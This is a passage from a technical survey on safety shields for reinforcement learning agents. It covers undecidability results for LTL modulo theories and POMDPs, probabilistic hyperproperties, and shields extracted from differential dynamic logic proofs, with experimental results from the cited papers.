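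*Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) gives a formula in which $x$ increases by 1 at each step until it reaches 42, so $x$ acts as a counter. Two such variables can hold the counters of a program like the ones in the PCTL proofs. A safety formula can then require that both counters start at zero, every step follows the program, and the program never reaches its halting instruction. If the system controls the counters, it can satisfy this formula exactly when the program runs forever, so no algorithm can decide realizability. The argument works over the real numbers as well as the integers.

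*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2024; published 2025) gives "$y$ always exceeds the previous $x$" as an example of a formula that makes synthesis undecidable. This formula alone is easy to satisfy, because the system can always set $y$ to the previous $x$ plus one. Synthesis can be undecidable only for a whole class of formulas, and whether it is depends on the class.

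Bhaskar and Praveen (2022), in *Realizability Problem for Constraint LTL*, study constraints that can compare numbers across steps but only with "less than" and "equals". Over the integers, realizability is still undecidable. In their proof, a counter is the difference between the environment's number and the system's. To add one to the counter, the environment should raise its number by exactly one, which such constraints can't state directly. But if the environment raises it by two or more, the system can expose the mistake by picking an integer strictly between the old value and the new one. (The formula in this proof isn't a safety formula, unlike the one above.)

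Between any two distinct real numbers there is always another, so the trick fails. The problem is decidable because an algorithm needs to track only the relative order of the last few values, and there are finitely many possible orders.

| What constraints can compare across steps | Numbers | Is realizability decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | integers with addition, or reals with addition and multiplication | yes |
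| order and equality | reals | yes, 2EXPTIME-complete |
| order and equality, for the system's variables only | integers | yes, 2EXPTIME-complete |
| order and equality, for both players' variables | integers | no |
| "the next value is this value plus one" | integers or reals | no |

The constraint "$y$ always exceeds the previous $x$" belongs to a decidable class over the real numbers if the other constraints also use only order and equality. Undecidability over the reals comes from arithmetic on values from different steps.

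*Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) identifies further decidable classes, including one that allows comparisons across steps as long as bounded memory is enough to track them. The results concern whether some finite run satisfies a formula, not synthesis.

### Anticipating the next value

Forbidding arithmetic across steps is a serious restriction for robots, because a robot's new position is its old position plus its last movement. Kim and colleagues try to avoid this restriction by predicting the next value one step early.

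In their example, an agent at position $x$ on a line moves by $a$ at each step. After visiting a region, it must stay out of that region for a given number of steps. The natural description of the movement is "$x$ equals the previous $x$ plus the previous $a$". They replace it with one condition for each region $r$:

$$G\big((x + a) \in r \;\rightarrow\; X\,(x \in r)\big).$$

The numbers $x$ and $a$ now come from the same step, and only a true-or-false value carries over to the next. Kim and colleagues call the formulas that allow this rewriting the anticipation fragment. They state that realizability is decidable for this fragment, and that the rewriting is possible whenever the current values determine the next ones.

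The rewriting seems to lose information, though. Suppose the agent starts at 0, can move at most 0.5 per step, and must leave the interval [0, 1) within two steps. It can do so by moving 0.5 twice. The rewritten condition guarantees only that the agent is somewhere in the interval after the first move, so the environment could put it back at 0, where it can't get out in time. This makes the rewritten rule unrealizable, even though the original is realizable.

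This error is safe because the rewritten formula assumes less about the environment, so any shield that works for it also works for the original. But a "no" answer for the rewritten formula doesn't rule out a shield for the original.

No rewriting could fix this in every case. The environment can hold a program's two counters while the system chooses whether to increase each counter by one, decrease it by one or leave it alone. The current values then determine the next ones, and the rest of the formula only has to test whether a counter is zero. This encoding meets the conditions that Kim and colleagues state, so an algorithm that always gave the right answer for the original formula would solve the halting problem.

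### Shields that get stuck

A designer can also skip synthesis and use a solver at each step to find an action that satisfies the rules. This works until the robot reaches a situation where no such action exists. Kim and colleagues call a shield proper if it can return a safe action in every situation. They check this before deployment by treating the sensor readings and the shield's memory as the environment's moves.

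In their main experiment, a robot with 23 distance readings has to drive to a target among obstacles without a map. One set of rules prevents collisions. Another prevents loops by forbidding the robot to repeat a recent action in the same place. For this purpose the shield divides the possible actions into cells and treats actions in the same cell as identical. Without checking realizability first, Kim and colleagues counted how many of 500 episodes reached a situation with no permitted action:

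| Steps the shield remembers | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A longer memory forbids more actions, and with fewer cells each ban covers more of them. The zero at the bottom right is the most informative result. According to the realizability check, this shield can get stuck, although it never did in 500 episodes. The check may be stricter than necessary because it also covers situations that a shielded robot could never reach.

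For the remaining experiments, Kim and colleagues used a setting that passed the check, apparently the one with 13 remembered steps and 30 cells. They tested two fully trained agents, two partly trained ones, and one that had lost its distance sensors. Each table entry gives the success rate and then the collision rate, averaged over five sets of 100 runs.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | The same, with the closest safe action |
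|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87%; 3% | 87%; 0% | 90%; 0% | 92%; 0% |
| Expert B | 88%; 3% | 87%; 0% | 90%; 0% | 90%; 0% |
| Moderate A | 77%; 1% | 76%; 0% | 79%; 0% | 80%; 0% |
| Moderate B | 85%; 4% | 85%; 0% | 87%; 0% | 87%; 0% |
| No distance sensors | 22%; 78% | 40%; 0% | 47%; 1% | 69%; 1% |

With the collision rules alone, the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out, and the loop rules helped it escape. The last agent still collided in about 1% of runs because the shield's own sensors missed some obstacles, and the proof covers only obstacles that appear in the sensor readings. Kim and colleagues also trained agents with a method that penalises unsafe behaviour instead of blocking it, and even the best of these collided in 5% to 9% of runs.

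In a second experiment, four agents had to cross a shared space while keeping a minimum distance apart. The shield reduced the collision rate from 35–49% to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97%. The comparison favors the shield because the agents had not been trained to avoid collisions.

Speed remains a problem. The shield searches for the closest safe action within a time limit and uses any safe action if time runs out, but finding one also requires a solver. Kim and colleagues list real-time operation as an open problem.

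### Explaining why no shield exists

When the check fails, the designer needs to know what to change. The synthesis tool can produce a winning strategy for the environment, but the strategy may be too large to read. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025), Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues look for short explanations instead.

The simplest kind is a fixed list of moves that leads to a violation whatever the replies. The algorithm writes out the formula for $k$ steps and uses a solver to check whether some values of $x$ lead to a violation for every choice of $y$. It tries $k=1$, then $k=2$, and so on. For the integer example with $y<x$, it finds no such list at $k=1$ and finds "1, then 2" at $k=2$.

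Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting to the system's moves. The algorithm then looks for a strategy in which each of the environment's moves may depend on the system's earlier moves. If a safety formula without comparisons across steps is unrealizable, such a strategy exists for some $k$. A reactive strategy can also be shorter than a fixed list of moves, needing two steps instead of four in one of the paper's examples.

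In a case study, a drone must avoid four danger zones in turbulent wind. One explanation shows the wind pushing the drone into a zone whatever the drone does. This is plausible given the simulator's settings, because along each axis the drone can move itself at most 0.5 per step, while the wind can move it up to 0.6. Another explanation shows the wind reversing direction and catching the drone after it has recovered. If real wind doesn't reverse that fast, the designer can add that limit as an assumption and try again.

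Across 16 test specifications, searching for fixed lists of up to 100 moves took 8 to 14 seconds, plus a few seconds for the abstraction. Searching for reactive strategies of up to 10 steps usually took several minutes and sometimes more than an hour, and half the cases gave no result at 20 steps.

### Is it worth insisting on completeness?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other synthesis methods accept richer formulas but may never stop. They argue that safety-critical uses need methods that are both sound and complete. Completeness is useful in practice because, if the method finds no shield, the designer knows that the specification has to change and can look for an explanation instead of waiting.

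Geatti, Gianola and Gigante defend the opposite choice for systems that store and process data. Checking such systems is undecidable anyway, so they call a method that solves every satisfiable instance "a compromise worth studying". Their procedure searches longer and longer runs, and always finds one that satisfies the formula if one exists.

That guarantee doesn't carry over to shields, which need a strategy that works against every environment rather than a single run. If formulas can express adding one from one step to the next, a shield may exist exactly when a particular program runs forever. Any sound method must therefore fail to find a shield in some cases where one exists. Searching further ahead also can't confirm every case where no shield exists. Suppose $y$ must be a non-negative whole number that decreases at every step. No strategy can satisfy this forever, but the system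 can do so for any given number of steps by starting with a large enough $y$, so the search never finds a number of steps $k$ within which the system must fail.

Still, synthesis happens before deployment, so a method that never stops leaves the designer without a shield but doesn't produce an unsafe one. Protecting people depends on soundness, and completeness mostly saves engineers time. The complete methods also work only for a narrower language. If the designer has to simplify a robot's movement to fit that language, as in the example with regions, the method is complete only for the simplified problem.

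It is sensible to try the decidable method first. If it reports that no shield exists, and the explanation depends on something the simplification introduced, such as the agent jumping back to 0, the designer can give the original formula to a tool that may run forever. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues cite several recent methods for synthesis over infinite domains, including Issy, which Heim and Dimitrova presented in 2025.

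## Partial observation and formulas that compare runs

Linear programming finds the lowest possible risk of a fall when the agent can see the current state. If the agent sees only part of the state, even questions about a single probability, with no nested formulas, become undecidable. Formulas that compare several runs are hard for the same reason.

### Policies that see nothing

Suppose a robot starts in the left or the right corridor, with probability 1/2 each:

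| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| left | goal | fall |
| right | fall | goal |

A robot that sees which corridor it is in reaches the goal with certainty, but one that sees nothing must act the same way in both corridors, so it falls with probability 1/2 whatever it does.

A deterministic policy that sees nothing is just a list of actions fixed in advance. Automata theory calls such a list a word. A probabilistic finite automaton has finitely many states, some of them accepting, and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter σ has a matrix $M_\sigma$ of transition probabilities. With a starting distribution π and a vector $f$ that has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for the others, the automaton accepts the word $\sigma_1 \ldots \sigma_m$ with probability

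$$\pi^{T} M_{\sigma_1} M_{\sigma_2} \cdots M_{\sigma_m} f.$$

The emptiness problem is to decide whether a probabilistic finite automaton accepts any word with probability above a given threshold. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that this is undecidable, and Anne Condon and Richard Lipton gave an independent proof in 1989. Rote (2024) presents both proofs in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*.

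If letters are actions and the accepting state is a goal that the automaton never leaves, the emptiness problem is whether a blind agent can reach the goal with probability above the threshold. Randomising doesn't help the agent, because a randomised blind policy's probability of reaching the goal is just an average of the probabilities for individual words.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, instead of the state itself, so its policy may use only past actions and observations. A blind agent is the special case where every state gives the same observation. Whether some policy reaches a goal with probability above a threshold is undecidable for blind agents, and therefore for POMDPs in general. Madani, Hanks and Condon published this result for POMDP planning in 1999.

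### Checking a program with coin tosses

Like the PCTL proofs, Condon and Lipton's proof starts from a program with two counters. It encodes an execution of the program as a word, with each counter value as a block of repeated letters. A finite automaton can check everything about this word except whether each counter value follows correctly from the one before. That would require counting without limit, so the automaton uses coin tosses for this part.

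Suppose the automaton reads $i$ copies of one letter and then $j$ copies of another, and must test whether $i = j$. It tosses a red coin twice for each of the first letters, an orange coin twice for each of the second, and a blue and a green coin once each for every letter. A coin is lucky if every toss lands heads. If $i = j$, the automaton tosses every coin the same number of times, so a lucky red or orange coin is exactly as likely as a lucky blue or green one.

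The automaton also tracks $i - j$ modulo 12, so it detects any difference that isn't a multiple of 12. If $i$ and $j$ differ by 12 or more, either the red or the orange coin is tossed at most $i + j - 12$ times, while the blue and green coins are each tossed $i + j$ times. A lucky red or orange coin is then at least $2^{11}$ times as likely as a lucky blue or green one.

Lucky coins are extremely rare, so the word repeats the whole execution many times. The automaton records a verdict on a repetition only if all its comparisons agree. It accepts after one "correct" verdict and rejects after ten "incorrect" ones. If the program halts, the automaton accepts some word with probability above 0.99. Otherwise, it accepts no word with probability above 0.01.

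No algorithm can tell an environment where a blind agent can reach the goal with probability 0.99 from one where its chance is never above 0.01. Accepting a small tolerance therefore doesn't help here, although it seemed to work for CPCTL by avoiding the borderline cases. The problem is still semi-decidable, because trying longer and longer action sequences will eventually find a good enough plan if one exists.

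Knowing the environment in advance doesn't necessarily make the problem decidable. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), Rote constructs a seven-state automaton for which emptiness is undecidable even though only the starting distribution varies. In a POMDP, that distribution is the agent's belief, the probability it assigns to each state given what it has seen. Shielding could therefore be undecidable even for a single small environment if the shield had to handle every possible belief.

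### Limits on risk alone

These results concern reaching a goal, whereas a safety rule may only limit the risk of reaching a bad state. A small change to the automaton shows that this is undecidable as well. Before each letter, let the run end with probability 1/2, in the bad state half the time and in a harmless state otherwise. Add an action "stop" that leads from accepting states to the harmless state and from all others to the bad one. If the agent stops after $n$ letters and the original automaton accepts its word with probability $p$, the total risk is

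$$\tfrac12\,(1 - 2^{-n}) + 2^{-n}(1 - p),$$

which is below 1/2 exactly when $p$ is above 1/2. Never stopping gives a risk of exactly 1/2. So no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent can keep its risk below 1/2.

For risk alone, though, a small tolerance seems to be enough. The lowest possible risk over $n$ steps is computable and gives a lower bound that rises to the true value as $n$ grows. An upper bound comes from plans that act for $n$ steps and then behave as if the true state were in some set from which the agent can avoid the bad state with certainty. Under the best policy, the remaining risk eventually becomes tiny, and the belief must then put almost all its weight on such a set, apart from runs that have already reached the bad state. The two bounds should therefore converge, so a designer could compute the lowest risk to any desired accuracy, given enough time.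 The same approach fails for reaching a goal because the agent's chance of reaching it within $n$ steps may stay near 0 for an unpredictably long time before rising.

### Asking for certainty

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) require the agent to avoid bad states with probability 1 and, usually, to reach a goal with probability 1. Their rule uses no probability threshold below 1.

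A policy breaks this rule if it could fail from even one possible state, however improbable, so an algorithm needs to track only which states are possible, not their probabilities. An MDP with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ nonempty sets of states, so the algorithm can examine them all. Deciding whether any policy satisfies the rule is EXPTIME-complete.

To see how the shield works, give the robot a third action, "look", which reveals the corridor with probability 0.3 and otherwise shows nothing.

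| Possible states | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| left, right | look |
| left | a, look |
| right | b, look |

The shield allows an action if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still satisfy the rule from the new set of possible states. The robot has to keep looking until it knows where it is, which eventually happens with probability 1.

Suppose that looking gives only a hint, which is correct 80% of the time. No hint rules out a corridor, so no policy satisfies the rule and no shield exists. But once the robot has seen five more hints for "left" than for "right", the probability that it is in the right corridor is only 1/1025. The method always correctly determines whether certainty is possible, but a "no" doesn't mean the robot has to run a large risk.

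As with a classical shield, the designer needs to know only which transitions are possible, and listing some that never happen doesn't make the shield unsafe. If the agent must also reach a goal, the list has to be exact, because otherwise the plan might depend on a transition that never happens.

Like the adaptive shield for the mine pump, this shield keeps the goal reachable but doesn't make the agent pursue it. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if, in any situation it returns to infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. There is no bound on how long reaching the goal takes.

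### Experiments under partial observation

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid environments, including a rover with noisy position and fuel readings and a maze where the agent doesn't know exactly where it starts. According to the appendix of a 2022 version of the paper, the models had 37 to 5,976 states, and computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds.

The table gives violations for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, averaged over the six environments. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, each with at most one violation. In the last two rows, the agent trained with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes.

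| Agent | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield preserved most of its benefit, but only the permanent shield prevented every violation.

The shield also made learning easier. In the maze, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded random agent reached the exit after about 47. An unshielded agent in the same maze that received the set of possible states and the shield's list of allowed actions as extra inputs did much worse than a shielded agent with only the ordinary observations, so the information alone didn't have the same effect.

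Requiring certainty sometimes reduced the reward. The shield made the rover turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of fuel. In very short episodes, an unshielded rover that took the risk often reached its destination in under 13 steps, while the shielded one ran out of time. In another environment, where the agent had to evade a faster robot, the shield hardly improved learning because many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely.

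A designer who wants to allow some risk can limit the number of steps instead. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that existing POMDP shields handle only guarantees that hold with certainty over unlimited time, and aims for probabilistic guarantees over a fixed number of steps. Only finitely many deterministic plans exist for a fixed number of steps, so the lowest risk is computable, but the number of plans grows very quickly as the step limit increases.

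### Rules about more than one run

Some rules concern how runs relate to each other. Suppose a program holds a secret that is either 0 or 1, and an observer sees its output. If the program starts in $s_0$ or $s_1$ depending on the secret, the output reveals nothing when, for every possible output $o$ and all policies σ and τ,

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}_{s_0}(F\,o) = \Pr\nolimits^{\tau}_{s_1}(F\,o).$$

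The policies here represent choices the program's designer doesn't control, such as the order in which parallel tasks run. No single run can show that the program leaks, because the rule compares probabilities from two starting points. Such rules are called probabilistic hyperproperties.

*HyperPCTL* (2018) extended PCTL to express such rules and gave an algorithm for checking them in Markov chains. For MDPs, *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) showed that checking HyperPCTL is undecidable in general but decidable for deterministic memoryless policies. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduced another logic, PHL, showed that checking it is also undecidable, and gave methods that can prove or refute formulas in a fragment of the logic.

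*Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues, 2025) uses hyperproperties to plan for several agents that can't communicate. Each agent moves in its own copy of an MDP and sees only that copy. A formula in the paper's logic, PHyperLTL, states that there are policies under which the runs together satisfy an LTL formula with at least a given probability. For example, two agents might have to reach a target by different plans while always being in the same region as each other, so that an observer who sees only regions can't tell the plans apart.

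### One probability constraint is enough

Earlier undecidability proofs for such logics used nested probability operators or at least two probability constraints. Pontiggia and colleagues need only one probability constraint, and their proof is a reduction from the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata.

The MDP has two separate parts. One is the probabilistic automaton, with letters as actions, which also records the last letter. The other records only the last letter and has no randomness. The formula holds if there is a policy for each part such that, with probability above λ, the last letters match at every step until the automaton accepts.

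The policy for the automaton observes the automaton's state, so on its own it could adapt its letters to each random outcome. The policy for the other part observes nothing random, so it always plays the same word. A run counts only if the letters match, so adapting gains nothing.

With the two corridors as the automaton, a policy that plays "a" on the left and "b" on the right always reaches the goal. But the other policy must commit to one letter, so the letters match only half the time and the probability is 1/2, as for a blind robot. In general, suitable policies exist exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ.

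The proof also applies to two agents with a shared goal, so planning for them is undecidable even when each sees its own state perfectly but not the other's.

### Searching with little or no memory

Pontiggia and colleagues also give an algorithm, PHSynt, that searches for deterministic memoryless policies. It first combines the copies of the MDP with an automaton for the LTL formula and computes the best policy for a central planner that sees every agent. That policy's value is an upper bound on what separate agents can achieve.

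If the central policy never uses information that an agent lacks, it splits into one policy per agent and the search ends. Otherwise, in some state an agent takes action $a$ or action $b$ depending on what another agent is doing. The algorithm divides the search into three cases, in which the agent always takes $a$ there, always takes $b$, or takes neither, and repeats the calculation for each case. It discards any case whose upper bound is too low. There are only finitely many memoryless policies, so the search must end.

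The designer gives the agents memory by adding it to the states of the MDP, as in bounded-memory synthesis for PCTL. The table compares PHSynt with Inf-JESP, a specialised multi-agent planner, on grid problems. PHSynt had one hour for each search, and Inf-JESP had about two hours and many random restarts. Every action could end the run in failure, so even the central planner's success probability is well below 1.

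| Problem | Grid | Central planner | PHSynt, no memory | PHSynt, one bit of memory | Inf-JESP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet at a target | 12×7 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Meet at a target | 19×11 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Arrive in a set order | 12×7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Arrive in a set order | 19×11 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Stay in matching regions | 4×4 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
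| Stay in matching regions | 15×9 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

PHSynt did better on most problems and was often much faster. On the larger meeting problem, it found its best policies in 47 seconds, and adding one bit of memory nearly doubled the success rate.

PHSynt also handled problems that Inf-JESP can't express, such as finding a single policy that hides where an agent started. But the combined model grows exponentially with the number of runs the formula compares. Checking whether an intruder could interfere with another agent's plan required combining four copies of a 22-state MDP, which produced about 51,000 states.

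Any policies that PHSynt returns achieve the stated probability. If the central planner's probability is too low, no policies can succeed, however much memory they have. If the search rules out the remaining cases one by one, it proves only that no policies with the chosen amount of memory succeed. When time runs out, the designer still has a range for the best achievable probability, which is 0.01 to 0.29 for the last problem in the table.

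PHSynt produces fixed policies, not a permissive shield, which would leave a learning agent some choice. To adapt its method to produce such a shield, a designer would have to work out which deviations by one agent are acceptable when the other agents can't see them.

### Comparing only the final probabilities

The rule about secrets is much easier to check than these planning problems, because it compares two overall probabilities without matching runs step by step. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, show that such comparisons are decidable, often in polynomial time, even for randomised policies with unlimited memory.

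To compare the probabilities of reaching two targets under one policy, the algorithm gives a reward of 1 on the first visit to one target and −1 on the first visit to the other. The expected reward is then the difference between the two probabilities, and linear programming finds its minimum and maximum. If the minimum and maximum are both 0, the probabilities are equal under every policy. If 0 lies between the minimum and maximum, some policy makes the probabilities equal, because the agent can choose at random, once at the start, between a policy that attains the minimum and one that attains the maximum.

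One example from Gerlach and colleagues is John von Neumann's trick for getting a fair coin from biased bits. It takes two bits, returns the first if they differ, and otherwise tries again. If the probability of a 0 can vary from bit to bit between 0.59 and 0.61, the probabilities of the two results differ in the worst case by 0.02/0.4802, or about 0.042. Using their tool, Gerlach and colleagues find that exact equality fails but equality within 0.05 holds.

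Memory and randomisation make this problem easier. If policies must be deterministic and memoryless, deciding whether some policy makes two probabilities equal is NP-complete, because the agent can no longer mix the policies that maximise and minimise the difference between those probabilities.

In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) extend the method to several comparisons at once and to targets that the agent must visit infinitely often. They also test it on security benchmarks for rules like the one about secrets. On a model with 13,039 states, their tool found a violation in under a second, while HyperPAYNT, a tool for more general hyperproperties, took 115 seconds. With 307,175 states, their tool took 23 seconds and HyperPAYNT produced no result within an hour.

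With exact arithmetic, this method's "yes" and "no" answers are final. With approximate arithmetic, the tool can also report that a case is too close to decide, though greater precision may settle it. The method can't check whether two runs look the same at every step, so it doesn't cover an observer who watches the agent continuously.

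## Continuous motion: shields from proofs in an undecidable logic

All the models so far change in steps, even those with real-valued variables. A car moves continuously between decisions, and it can hit something halfway through a step. The logic that engineers use to prove such a car safe is undecidable, yet researchers have extracted working shields from its proofs. This is the strongest evidence that undecidable logics can be useful for shielding.

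### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system combines differential equations with sudden changes. For example, a car's position and speed follow differential equations while its acceleration stays fixed, and the acceleration jumps whenever the controller picks a new value.

No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether the system can reach a bad state. The jumps alone make the problem undecidable, because two real-valued variables can store a program's counters, as in the earlier proofs.

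Some questions about reaching a set of states are hard even in much simpler systems, where there are no choices or randomness and each step multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix. According to *Stability Checking of Markov Jump Linear Systems via Probabilistic Temporal Logic* (Becker and Hermanns, 2026), these questions encode the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever hits zero. The paper describes this as a longstanding open problem.

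### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic (dL), which André Platzer developed, describes a hybrid system as a short program.

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | set x to the value of e |
| ?Q | continue only if Q is true |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | follow the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| α ; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
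| α* | repeat α any number of times |

The formula $[\alpha]P$ means that P is true after every possible run of α. A typical safety statement has the form

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\, \text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe},$$

where "ctrl" is the controller's choice and "plant" is the motion that follows. In words, if the system starts in an acceptable state, it stays safe however many times the controller acts.

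dL has assignments, tests, choices and loops, which are all a two-counter program needs, so a dL formula can express that such a program never halts. No procedure can confirm every true statement of this kind, so dL is undecidable and no set of proof rules can prove all its true formulas.

A person therefore guides the proof in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant that checks every step. The person mainly supplies an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, guarantees safety, and still holds after each pass through the loop.

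### Proving that a car stops in time

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a train that must stop before a given point. The same model fits a car at position $x$ with speed $v$, approaching a stop line at $e$. At least once every $T$ seconds, the controller either brakes at rate $B$ or accelerates at rate $A$. It may always brake, but may accelerate only if the line is far enough away.

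A car that brakes from speed $v$ travels another $v^2/(2B)$ before it stops, which suggests the invariant

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e.$$

Braking for $t$ seconds leaves the left side unchanged:

$$\Big(x + vt - \tfrac12 Bt^2\Big) + \frac{(v - Bt)^2}{2B} = x + \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

Accelerating increases it, and the increase is largest after the full $T$ seconds. The invariant therefore survives if the controller accelerates only when

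$$x + vT + \tfrac12 AT^2 + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

Once the invariant is chosen, the remaining steps are routine. The differential equations have polynomial solutions, so each step is a statement about real numbers that Tarski's method can decide. Feng and colleagues note that this holds whenever the solutions are polynomials and the model contains no unknown functions.

Suppose the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and the controller acts every half second. The table shows an agent that accelerates once and then brakes for as long as it has to.

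| Distance to the line | Speed | Distance needed to accelerate | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m/s | 54.35 m | brake, accelerate |
| 49.75 m | 21 m/s | 59.15 m | brake |
| 39.88 m | 18.5 m/s | 47.53 m | brake |
| 9.25 m, after three seconds of braking | 6 m/s | 8.15 m | brake, accelerate |

### Turning the proof into a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) turns such a proof into a shield. A person first writes the model and proves it safe in KeYmaera X. The ModelPlex tool then extracts two run-time conditions, along with proofs that they are correct.

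The first condition, the controller monitor, checks whether the proven controller could have chosen a given action. For the car, the monitor always accepts braking, and it accepts acceleration if the inequality above holds. Evaluating the monitor takes a few multiplications and one comparison, however hard the proof was to find. The agent can use any learning algorithm, but it chooses only among the actions the monitor accepts.

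The second condition, the model monitor, checks after each step whether the observed motion fits the differential equations. If the car brakes from 20 m/s for half a second, it should slow to 17.5 m/s and travel 9.375 m. On ice, it might slow only to 19.5 m/s and travel 9.875 m. Under the equations, no braking time up to half a second gives both that speed and that distance, so the monitor detects the mismatch.

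Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, the agent stays safe during training and afterwards. The guarantee covers infinitely many positions and speeds, and it has no time limit. The open-ended search for a proof happens before deployment, so it doesn't delay the shield's decisions when the agent has to act.

### When reality departs from the model

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car. The agent had to avoid a crash without losing the car in front. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. In the disturbed environment, the gap between the cars suddenly shrank by 2 units with probability 5%.

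| Environment | Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Shielded | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Unshielded | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed | Shielded | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed | Unshielded | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

Fulton and Platzer write that the shielded agent fell behind less often than the unshielded one, but in their results it fell behind more often. Most of the runs that would have ended in a crash ended with the follower falling behind instead. The shielded agent followed steadily in fewer than 4% of cases, though this was more than six times as often as the unshielded agent. The experiment supports the safety claim much better than the claim that the shield helps the agent learn to drive well.

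When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the shield stops restricting the agent. Fulton and Platzer reason that a proof about the wrong model no longer justifies ruling anything out, and the agent may need an action that the proof didn't cover. But this removes the protection just when the car is on ice. The classical shield also stops protecting the agent when the environment does something its abstraction doesn't allow. A more cautious designer could make the shield brake fully instead, although there would be no proof that braking was safe.

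In a variant, the agent earns reward for returning to situations that the model describes. Crashes fell from 3 to 2 with disturbances at 5% of steps, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

Fulton and Platzer's follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), starts with several plausible models and discards those that observations contradict. This helps only if one of the models is accurate.

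### Shields that adapt to measurements

A designer can also make the model pessimistic, but the shield is then stricter than necessary in better conditions. For example, if the model assumes a wet-road braking rate of 5 m/s², the shield requires 54.35 m before it allows acceleration at 20 m/s. On a dry road, where the car can brake at 8 m/s², 37.8 m would be enough.

Feng and colleagues reduce this effort by proving safety for a family of models at once. In one example, a command $u$ gives a train an acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline{\theta}$ and $\varphi$ is at most $\overline{\varphi}$, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi}$. The proof holds for any correct bounds, so the shield can use tighter ones as the agent collects measurements. With $B = 5$, raising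 $\underline{\theta}$ from 0.7 to 0.95 and lowering $\overline{\varphi}$ from 0.5 to 0.05 increases the guaranteed braking rate from 3 to 4.7 m/s². A train travelling at 20 m/s is then guaranteed to stop within 43 m instead of 67 m.

Measurements are noisy, so each bound has some chance of being wrong. The designer sets a limit on the total chance of error, and each improvement to a bound uses up part of it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and the agent allows a 10⁻⁸ chance of error for one improvement. A bound from one measurement then needs a margin of about 2.8 m/s², while a bound from the average of 100 measurements needs only about 0.28 m/s².

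The agent can learn when to spend the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep the measurements that justify faster driving and ignore the rest. The shield uses each measurement in at most one control cycle. Under these rules, Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of ever breaking the safety rule is at most the budget, if the model's assumptions hold.

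They tested the method with three training runs per task. "Fixed shield" means a shield that ignores the measurements.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crossing the same hill repeatedly | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular slopes, low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on gentler slopes, high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
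| Robot looking for a bridge in the dark | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

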